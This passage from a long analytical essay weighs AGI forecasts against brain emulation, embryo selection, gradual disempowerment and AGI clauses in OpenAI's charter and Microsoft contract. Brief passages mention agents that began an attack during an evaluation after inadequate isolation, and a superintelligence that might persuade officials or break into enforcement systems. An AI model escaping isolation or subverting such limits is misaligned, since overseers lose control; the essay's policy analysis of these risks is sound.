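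Nobody outside a few companies can check whether the new paradigm is close. Byrnes admits that existing theories of the cortex disagree, and that simulations based on them are rudimentary and have no practical use today. The brain is proof that efficient learning is possible, but not that engineers are close to achieving it or that it would run on a gaming graphics card. Sutskever accepts that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the problem harder. His research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, so it may resemble what Byrnes fears. Nvidia saw some of this research before investing, which is weak evidence that his lab, SSI, has something promising, though Nvidia also gains a customer for its chips.

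Byrnes wrote in 2025 that imitation naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge, but OpenAI's agents have since produced a Navier–Stokes proof that no mathematician had found. People still directed those agents, which fits his other claim that language models can't carry out large projects without people keeping them on track. His new paradigm remains possible, but his dismissal of the current one looks too confident.

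If Byrnes is right, AGI would be useless as a warning that superintelligence is coming. He counts his two years from the first impressive results, so the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be even shorter, and the public would probably see neither until the end of that period. He concludes that safety research on brain-like AI has to begin while the field still looks unimportant. A government that gives his scenario only a 5% chance could reasonably pay for some of that work now, since the evidence would come too late. It could also ask SSI for the same private test results it asks of OpenAI, including how quickly its systems learn an unfamiliar job. SSI has no product, but that is a poor reason to exempt it, because the only product it plans is superintelligence.

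## Brain emulation and embryo selection

Byrnes expects engineers to figure out the brain's learning algorithm and build AI from it. But people might also surpass human intelligence by working with brains they don't understand. Researchers have worked out two of the non-AI routes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the most detail. Brain emulation would copy a brain into software, and embryo selection would let parents who use IVF pick the embryo with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. Neither requires building a general AI first, so either could falsify the order premise if it were fast enough.

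### Copying a brain

An emulation reproduces how a brain works inside as well as how it behaves. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory.

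Making one takes three steps:

1. Scanning. Technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. Reconstruction. Software lines up the images, traces every neuron and finds the synapses, where neurons connect. People correct its mistakes. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
3. Simulation. A computer works out how each neuron responds to its inputs, moment by moment, while the model controls a real or simulated body.

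Brain emulation is attractive because nobody has to know what makes a brain intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue in *Whole Brain Emulation* that it is enough to have a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes. Their main assumption is that details below some scale don't matter, just as an engineer can predict what a computer program does without tracking electrons. Emulation won't work if brains are instead like turbulence, which nobody can predict without modelling the small eddies.

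Most experts at a 2007 workshop guessed that the level of detail needed to emulate a brain was in the range below. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain in real time.

| What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Year, at the pace of ordinary computers | Year, at the pace of supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of each neuron and state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
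| Also voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Also concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

They concluded that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if the level of detail in the middle row is enough. The dates in the first and last rows are 45 years apart for ordinary computers and 25 for supercomputers, so the date depends heavily on how much detail is necessary, which neuroscientists still don't know.

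### From a copied person to a superintelligence

A faithful emulation of a physicist's brain would be as general as the physicist from the moment it started running. It would know physics, hold conversations and be able to learn a new trade. So emulation doesn't skip AGI in the sense of human-level ability, but reaches it without AI research. It would also produce a system at almost exactly human level, which Genewein and colleagues think machine learning is unlikely to do.

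Making a brain emulation more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent than the original brain, as Chalmers noted, but its owners could run it faster and make more copies. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the economy that might result. In his scenario, employers mostly use copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and they can train one copy and then duplicate it. A typical emulated brain, or "em", thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. The research field that Genewein and colleagues use as their standard for superintelligence does about 300,000 person-years of work in a decade. At Hanson's speed, 300 ems would do that in a year, although none of them would be more intelligent than the person they came from.

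The first emulations would probably be much slower than that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay whose author made rough estimates with Claude's help, says one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because the state of every synapse has to fit in memory. The model has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one update before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds per update, but the calculations alone take about 11. The essay estimates a limit of about five times human speed. At a thousand times human speed, the chips would have 0.1 microseconds per update, which is less than a signal needs to cross the network and return.

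On those figures, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. At five times human speed, they would need 30 years to do what Hanson's 300 ems do in one. Each would cost $40,000 an hour to run, or at least $8,000 per hour of human work, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Hanson was describing a mature industry with purpose-built hardware, so both estimates could be right, but a race to superintelligence depends on the early versions.

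### Flies, mice and people

The largest complete connectome is that of a male fruit fly. According to ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, Google and the Janelia research campus published it in September 2026 after about a decade of work. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. Developers soon linked a simulation of it to the video game DOOM, but they themselves chose which neurons would control turning, walking and shooting.

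In March, a founder of the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Neuroscientists asked how it could control a body without a modelled equivalent of the spinal cord, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, responded by asking the field to agree on what would count as success.

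Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to brain emulation. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), argues that the hard part is collecting the data to set each neuron's parameters.

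Mapping the connections between neurons is quickly getting cheaper. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price has to fall to one cent per neuron. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER has already cut the correction work that people have to do about 80-fold.

Recording what living neurons do is harder. Researchers can record about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording a whole mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Builders of a human emulation would instead have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. This has partly worked in flies. Schons describes a 2024 model built from a fly's wiring diagram. Its activity during feeding matched recordings from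 real flies reasonably well, although its builders had silenced most of the virtual brain. Researchers have not solved the general problem of inferring function from structure.

Learning is the least understood part of brain emulation. Most brain models keep the strength of their synapses fixed, so they can react but can't form lasting memories. A human emulation like that might behave sensibly for some minutes, but it would have the same gap that gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that a copy with slightly wrong learning rules might drift away from the original, as a person might change on long-term medication. Checking for this takes time, because a copy can seem fine for an hour and go wrong over a month. A copied mind is general from the start only if its builders get the learning rules right.

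Schons expects a good emulation of a fly-sized brain in three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains. It would have no particular person's memories, so developers would have to educate it before it could do the kind of work Hanson describes.

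The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise gives "a few decades", but one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so the estimate is hardly independent. An older paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), gave a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

IVF often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Parents can then implant the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. The gain depends on how many embryos they have and how well the score predicts:

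expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √(v/2)

E(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. *v* is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and the formula halves it because full siblings vary genetically only about half as much as the general population.

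In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which in the formula corresponds to a score that explains 50% of the variation. The first column of gains shows their estimates, and the other columns apply the same calculation to scores that explain less of the variation.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain in IQ points, v = 50% | v = 33% | v = 10% |
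|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 19.7 | 10.9 |

The gain from each extra embryo shrinks quickly. Going from 10 to 100 adds about seven points at most, and a normal IVF cycle produces far fewer than 100. The table also assumes that every embryo could become a healthy baby.

Genetic studies since 2014 make the first column look too generous. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which uses genetic findings from 2016 and 2017, found that common variants could explain at least 33% of the variation in existing intelligence scores, and over 44% with better intelligence tests. It estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain at most nine IQ points. The genetic scores built so far have explained much less of the variation. In 2018 Lee and colleagues used data from about 1.1 million people to build scores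 that explained 7–10% of the variation in cognitive performance, which makes the last column more realistic. Even that may be too high, because part of a score's predictive power comes from differences between families, which don't help in choosing between embryos from the same parents.

A small average gain has a larger effect at the extremes. About 1.3 people in 1,000 have an IQ above 145, and an 11.5-point average gain would raise that to about 13. But if only 1% of babies came from selected embryos, the number of people in their generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 8%, or by about 2% if the gain were 5.2 points. Shulman and Bostrom expect effects over 50 years that are "significant (but likely not drastic)", which seems about right, or perhaps a little high.

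Repeating selection over several generations could raise IQ far more. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos in each generation would add less than 65 IQ points over five generations and less than 130 over ten. They give upper bounds because they expect diminishing returns. With ordinary families, five generations take over a century. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells, they could run those generations in a laboratory before any child was born, but nobody has had a baby this way. The larger estimates also assume that thousands of small genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them, so it's hard to rely heavily on these estimates.

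### Growing up takes 28 years

A child from an embryo chosen in early 2027 would be born that autumn and, if all goes well, finish a doctorate at 28, in 2055. They might not lead a research group until the 2060s. A higher genetic score would not shorten this delay, and the trained researcher could not be copied.

| Milestone | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| An AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than its AI coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median); 80% likely by January 2035 (Halstead) |
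| First human brain emulation | Late 2040s, with an error of 20–50 years (Schons) |
| Embryo chosen in 2027 finishes a doctorate | 2055 |
| Embryo from five one-year rounds of laboratory selection, starting in 2035, finishes a doctorate | 2068 |

Sutskever's range for when a machine will learn as well as people ends at about 2045. That is before the central date for brain emulation and ten years before the first doctorate earned by someone selected as an embryo. Such a machine isn't necessarily AGI, but the gap is wide enough to allow for the difference.

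So embryo selection will almost certainly not overtake machine AGI. Emulation could do so if AI progress stalled for 20 years while brain research met or beat its schedule. That is possible, but a stall would also remove some of the help that better AI gives brain research by tracing neurons faster and designing better experiments. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that superintelligent AI could produce a human emulation in about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically in over a year, because preparing tissue and growing neurons take time however clever the researcher is. Emulation is therefore more likely to be a product of superintelligence than a way to reach it.

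Brain research could also bring machine AGI forward. The 2026 essay estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would speed it up by about a day on average. If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs one simple learning algorithm, a good brain map might speed it up by much more, and people who funded the map as a safer alternative to AI could end up helping to build AGI.

### If AI development stopped for decades

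The order premise holds up against biological routes mainly because AI is advancing so fast. If governments halted AI development from 2028 to 2058, the first human emulation would appear about ten years before the halt ended, on Schons's central estimate. By the end of the halt, the first researchers from selected embryos would have had their doctorates for three years, and there would be very few of them. Emulation could therefore matter a great deal, but embryo selection would need a much longer halt or laboratory-made generations to have a large effect.

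But emulation might not be possible under such a halt. The chips needed for one emulation would be enough to train a large AI model, so a treaty that banned big computing clusters would ban emulations too. If the treaty exempted brain research, AI developers would have an obvious way around it. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a copied person counts as AI and whether the copy may do AI research.

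The 2026 essay considers a different halt, which begins once AI is good enough to help build emulations within 12 months. It asks how much it would be worth to have them ready a little sooner. If the halt has the same chance of collapsing every month, and earlier spending brings emulations forward by Δ months from a build time of *T* months, the chance that this makes the difference is at most

Δ / (e × T), where e ≈ 2.718

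The essay guesses that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, so the chance is at most 0.9%. It puts the chance of such a halt, in a world where emulations are useful, at 1%. These are guesses, but spending now would achieve little unless the saving were many times larger. The essay also doubts that people should trust an emulation more than a well-tested AI. Scanning kills the volunteer if they are still alive, and nobody can later recover data the scan missed.

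Embryo selection is difficult to use as policy because a government has to act decades before it sees results. If it wants more gifted researchers in 2055, it has to permit or pay for selection around 2027, long before it can know whether AI will still be on hold. Where the law bans choosing embryos for intelligence, changing it would add years to the 28-year wait.

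## Social change that does not wait for superintelligence

Brain emulation and embryo selection will probably come too late to overtake AI. But AI could easily change who has work, who governs and what people believe before superintelligence arrives, because these changes only require AI that is good enough for many people to use. Some researchers have therefore built their forecasts around such changes and given AGI a minor role. They disagree about how fast society will change and whether people will like the result. If any of them is right, a government that plans around a single AI milestone could prepare for the wrong problem or start too late.

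### What AI transforms first

In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three hypothetical ways AI could first have a major impact.

| Path | What happens before superintelligence | What is most worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement | Prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown |
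| Turbocharged economy | AI does larger and larger tasks in many industries, some people become extremely rich, and many lose their jobs | Learn to use huge amounts of automated labour well, and plan for governments that can't keep up with companies |
| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements | Plan for large-scale coordination, and guard against AI that misleads its users |

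The order matters because an early change affects who has power, what tools they have and how well they understand AI, and so how they handle the next change. Suppose a company builds the same AGI in 2032 on each of three paths. The sensible preparations differ because the circumstances do. On the silent path, the officials who have to respond are much like today's, and few have managed an AI agent. On the economic path, they may have years of experience with agents but less influence than the companies that run them. On the epistemic path, a minister might ask an AI forecaster with a five-year public record whether a proposed safeguard would fail.

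Forethought argues that concentrating on AGI, even for someone who thinks it matters most, is a bet on something close to the silent path. The bet could make sense if AGI arrived too quickly for anything else to spread, or if safety researchers could do the most good in a world where hardly anyone else was paying attention. Forethought doubts both. Current systems already seem close to being able to cause large changes, and technology rarely advances in big jumps. Forethought also finds many of the proposals for dealing with a silent explosion underwhelming, though it admits this is subjective.

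Byrnes's brain-like AI is a good example of the silent path, because it would look unimpressive until shortly before it became superintelligent. Nobody can rule it out. But the AI of 2026 was already affecting software, mathematics and computer security while its developers were still using it to speed up research, so if the current approach leads to superintelligence, the path won't be very silent.

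Forethought also thinks people can influence the order in which changes come. Investors and governments could, for instance, speed up tools for coordination so that people have them before superintelligence arrives. Only people working now can shape the first changes, while people working on AI in ten years can deal with the problems of that period, probably with far more AI help. This is a good argument for early work if people can predict what the first changes will be, but Forethought is less confident in its guesses about the order than in its view that the order matters.

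"First" is also hard to define here. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the article, acknowledges that the changes will mostly be continuous and will often overlap. People could therefore argue about whether the economic transformation has begun, much as they argue about AGI, but they would have less need to settle the question. A government can respond to rising unemployment without deciding whether the economy counts as turbocharged.

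### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no AI system plots against anyone. On the economic path, by contrast, people learn to live with AI agents and go on running things.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. About 60% of US GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people can buy coffee because somebody will pay for their work. Kulveit and colleagues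 think this dependence matters more than votes or boycotts, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

Put together, their mechanisms could work like this in a single country:

1. Companies give more tasks to AI because their competitors do. Wages may rise at first, since people are still needed for the remaining tasks.
2. Students and employers stop paying for training in jobs they expect AI to take, which makes people easier to replace.
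3. Wages shrink as a share of income. Households have less influence over what companies produce, and strikes lose their force.
4. The government gets most of its revenue from AI companies. It also uses AI for administration and policing, so it depends less on taxpayers and on officials who might refuse an order.
5. Companies and the government use their AI systems and money to shape public opinion in favour of further automation.
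6. Elections continue, but AI systems draft and interpret laws that few voters or politicians can follow.

Each decision to automate can look sensible to whoever makes it, because a company that refuses may lose customers and a country that refuses may fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture as to wages and police forces. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with their community, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea can survive without thriving human believers. Their early, mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later take on the same character after a few lines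 of prompting.

### Rich but outbid

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The invented figures below show how people could go hungry even in a booming economy. The figures are based on the assumption that people and AI-run businesses spend the same fraction of their money on land, whose supply is fixed.

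| Size of the economy | Share of spending that people control | What people can spend | Share of land they can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.2% |

In the third row, people have five times as much money as they started with and can probably buy better medicine and entertainment than anyone today. But AI-run businesses outbid them for 95% of the land. Food, housing and energy all need land, so these could become unaffordable while almost everything else got cheaper. People might not react in time, partly because economic growth would look excellent throughout.

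The table leaves out ownership. If people own the AI businesses, they also own the businesses' money, and the danger is that a few owners have nearly all of it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to oversee closely. This reply is less convincing while courts and police are human, because an owner who doesn't understand a business can still sell it or shut it down.

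### Whether people could stop it

A more obvious objection is that people would notice what was happening and use one institution to protect themselves from another. Voters who lost their wages could demand that the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would partly shift the problem from the economy to the state, because the public would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on the public for taxes. They point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens.

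Norway suggests that this outcome isn't inevitable. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built while a state still needs its people may survive after it stops needing them, which is a reason to settle questions of ownership and political rights before most work is automated.

AI could also help people resist. An assistant that truly served its user might explain an obscure law or find allies for a campaign. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that making every AI system obey its user isn't enough. A navigation app can give each driver the route they asked for and still leave all of them in a traffic jam. Someone with authority has to manage the traffic as a whole, and in this scenario the authorities have less and less reason to listen to the public.

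*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a different weakness in gradual scenarios, including this one. They assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence, but it might not. People without wages buy less, so the companies that sell to them have less to spend on AI. Angry voters could also elect a government that restricts AI. The process could stall halfway for years, with high unemployment and weak unions but with people still in charge of the army. Rivalry between countries would discourage such a pause, and nobody knows whether it would outweigh the pressures to slow down.

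The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe also includes AGI, because AI that replaced people in nearly every role, including police officer and investor, would have to be at least as general as the median-human definition requires. But the process begins well before AGI, with decisions such as whether to train for a career, and continues long after it, so no date stands out as the time to act. They suggest watching labour's share of income, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These are hard to measure, but they at least track what people would be losing.

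### AGI as a non-event

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that AI's effects will be gradual, but they are much less worried about losing control. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that it will have little effect.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because an explosion was impossible to miss and the weapon changed world politics at once. They expect AGI to have neither property. If a company announces it, they write, businesses and policymakers will have no reason to change their plans.

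*AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation by Narayanan published by the World Bank, describes how technology changes a society in four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users try it, perhaps by making simple apps. Finally, people and organisations change how they work, which can mean retraining staff, redesigning jobs and amending laws. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it transformed the world because it lasted so long. At 3% a year, an economy is 4.4 times larger after 50 years.

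Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, such as being able to prove a theorem, from power, such as being allowed to order laboratory materials or direct an experiment. People can grant or withhold power. However clever a medical AI is, it can't do all of a medical researcher's job unless people let it run trials on patients. So no laboratory test can settle whether an AI "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI requires, because that depends partly on laws and workplaces.

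They doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, but concede they could be wrong and want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They add that AGI could arrive long before or long after such self-improvement. That fits the evidence from Anthropic, where research sped up substantially while people were still disputing whether any model was AGI.

### How fast adoption has been

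In a September 2025 update on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later.

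The early slowdown in ChatGPT's growth was a poor guide to later chatbot use. By December 2025, about a billion people were using chatbots at least once a week, according to Forethought. That figure covers all chatbots, not only ChatGPT, and weekly use can be as minor as asking about a recipe, which would hardly transform society.

The figure for thinking models also supports the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, so millions of people didn't have to learn a new habit. Forethought describes the same effect with spam filters, which spread quickly because email services built them in. Some barriers to adoption therefore last only until someone designs a better product, though better design doesn't remove others, such as licensing rules for doctors.

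Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the feeling that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed to a cognitive bias, but they now think there is a real reason for it. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet had to wait until they could afford a computer, which gave them time to get used to the idea of going online. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made adoption slightly faster but makes it feel dramatically faster.

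Reliability helps explain why high test scores don't immediately lead to use at work. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), a later paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan suggests that developers should measure AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Imagine two AI travel agents that each book 90% of trips correctly. One fails only on trips with three or more flights, so a company can give those trips to its staff and automate the rest. The other fails at random, so someone has to check every booking.

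Most of these figures are from 2025 or earlier and describe the general public. Adoption inside AI companies has been much faster, judging by Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research Claude leads. One would expect AI developers to face few barriers, since their staff understand the product and can change their own procedures. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a basic difference between *AI 2027*, in which a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation, and Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view, in which progress depends on constant feedback from use in the world. If a few companies can do most of the work of building superintelligence themselves, slow adoption by hospitals and schools is weak evidence about when it will arrive.

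The Hugging Face attack is as big a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor as it is for Drexler, because they write that AI's risks arise in deployment rather than development, and the attack began in a developer's evaluation. They could fairly answer that OpenAI gave the agents more power than it meant to by failing to isolate them properly. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and better isolation is the kind of external limit they recommend.

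OpenAI's treatment of Astra supports half of their argument, because the company acted on a threshold in one field, hacking, rather than on AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves moved some way towards using thresholds for individual fields. They plan to turn their agent leaderboard, HAL, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to have transformative effects in particular fields.

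### The price of supervision

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on fast adoption, so slow adoption doesn't refute it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to develop gradually, over a few decades, into something like AGI that can replace people in much of what they do. The post argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that outcome, which is also close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

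The main disagreement between Kulveit and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor is about supervision. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people closely in charge to lose to companies that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, with regulation to reinforce them where necessary. Both pressures already exist. A hospital that let an unsupervised AI harm a patient would face lawsuits, while a company that let one write thousands of bland advertisements might only save money. Much depends on who bears the harm from mistakes. If the company does, competition favours supervision, at least until AI makes fewer mistakes than its supervisors. Competition favours dropping supervision when the harm falls on the public or builds up too slowly for anyone to sue over. Most of the harms Kulveit and colleagues describe are like this.

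### What a superintelligence could undo

People who expect superintelligence soon have the same reply to all these accounts. They argue that an aligned superintelligence could find the unemployed new sources of income, repair public institutions and clear up any confusion earlier AI had caused, while a misaligned one would take over and make earlier unemployment irrelevant. Either way, the earlier changes would be temporary and alignment would be the only problem worth working on.

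The reply is strongest against Narayanan and Kapoor. A superintelligence might found better companies itself instead of waiting for existing ones to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important limits, such as laws and access to the physical world, lie outside the AI, so making it cleverer doesn't remove them. That is reassuring if the AI respects those limits, but much less so if it can persuade officials to lift them or can break into the systems that enforce them.

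The reply to Forethought and to Kulveit and colleagues depends on an aligned superintelligence wanting to undo the damage. But an aligned superintelligence would do what somebody intended, and earlier social changes help determine whose intentions those are. If a small group has taken control of the government, their superintelligence may not treat the takeover as damage to be repaired.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems to aligned superintelligence, but not those that arise before it does or those that people will lose the chance to solve if they wait.

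People can partly leave drug discovery for later. If AI will soon find promising drugs far faster than chemists can, money spent now on searching by hand helps only until that AI arrives and its results far exceed the earlier work. A ten-year search is largely wasted if the AI arrives in five years, but if people wait for the AI and it takes thirty, patients will have waited twenty years longer than they had to. So even here, the case for waiting depends on confidence about when the AI will arrive and on people using what it finds. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that decision-makers may be slow to adopt good AI advice or may ignore what they dislike.

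A president or the head of an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to gain complete control of a country before superintelligence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI taking over by itself, because a takeover is easier when the AI has help from people who are already powerful. Any superintelligence built later would belong to the people who had seized control, so nobody else could rely on it to undo the takeover.

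An agreement between the United States and China to share power is an example of an opportunity that disappears. Each could promise that if it builds superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning the race, the other has a 20% chance, and the winner would control everything. They could agree instead to divide the world's resources 80 to 20. A country that valued each extra share equally would be indifferent, because a certain 20% would be worth the same as a 20% chance of everything. But the first fifth probably matters much more to a country than the last fifth. If the value of a share is its square root, the agreement is worth about 0.89 to the stronger country, compared with 0.8 for racing, and about 0.45 to the weaker one, compared with 0.2.

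| | Value of racing | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Likely winner, before the race is decided | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Likely loser, before the race is decided | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| The winner, afterwards | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Both countries gain by agreeing before either has won, but once one has won, it would do better by refusing to agree and would be tempted to break any agreement it had already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very difficult and suggest that AI could help. But treaties can take years to negotiate, so the two governments would have to start before they had that help, while each still thought it might lose.

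## What laws, contracts and safety rules are tied to

Anyone who writes a treaty, law or contract about AI must decide when its terms apply. Existing rules use several conditions, including the arrival of AGI, how general a model is, how much computation went into training it, and what it can do in one dangerous field. Some recent documents refer to superintelligence by name. These examples test the decision-point premise, the claim that the important choices depend on AGI's arrival.

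### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The clearest promise tied to AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which is also the source of the company's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It left the details to later agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition.

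The trigger in OpenAI's charter is better designed than most AGI triggers because it depends on a forecast. OpenAI would have to act up to two years before AGI, so nobody would need to agree that AGI had arrived. But the charter doesn't say who should estimate the chance of success, and the condition is hard to apply when several companies are close. Suppose AGI is certain within two years, and OpenAI and four rivals are equally likely to build it first. If "success" means being first, each rival has a 20% chance, which is below the 50% threshold, so OpenAI never has to stop competing. If it means building AGI at all, all four rivals could pass 50% at the same time, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

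OpenAI now seems to give little weight to its promise to step aside for another project. In April 2026 its chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which no longer mentions the promise, according to Euronews (2026). It describes OpenAI as a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago and commits the company to being open about any changes to the principles. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. That month, the company's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) kept AGI in the mission statement but described the company's work as guided by five principles, including democratization and resilience.

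OpenAI's promise to stand aside would still apply on paper if a rival skipped AGI and went straight to superintelligence, since a superintelligence would also outperform people at most valuable work. But OpenAI would struggle to estimate the chances that a secretive company like SSI would succeed. If it were unclear when AI had reached AGI, OpenAI could easily avoid the promise. The charter predicts that AI will have a broad impact on society before AGI, but the promise doesn't cover decisive effects in that period. For example, the promise wouldn't require OpenAI to stand aside for a rival about to finish a dangerous hacking system.

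### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

A great deal of money also once depended on the term "AGI" in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

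The charter's definition was too vague for that purpose. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. Under that test, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A profit test is more concrete, but it doesn't measure general intelligence. A narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertising might pass, and a brilliant general system might not if its owner gave it away. Fletcher and Khan add that it is unclear whether the AI has to create new economic value itself or whether ordinary product income counts.

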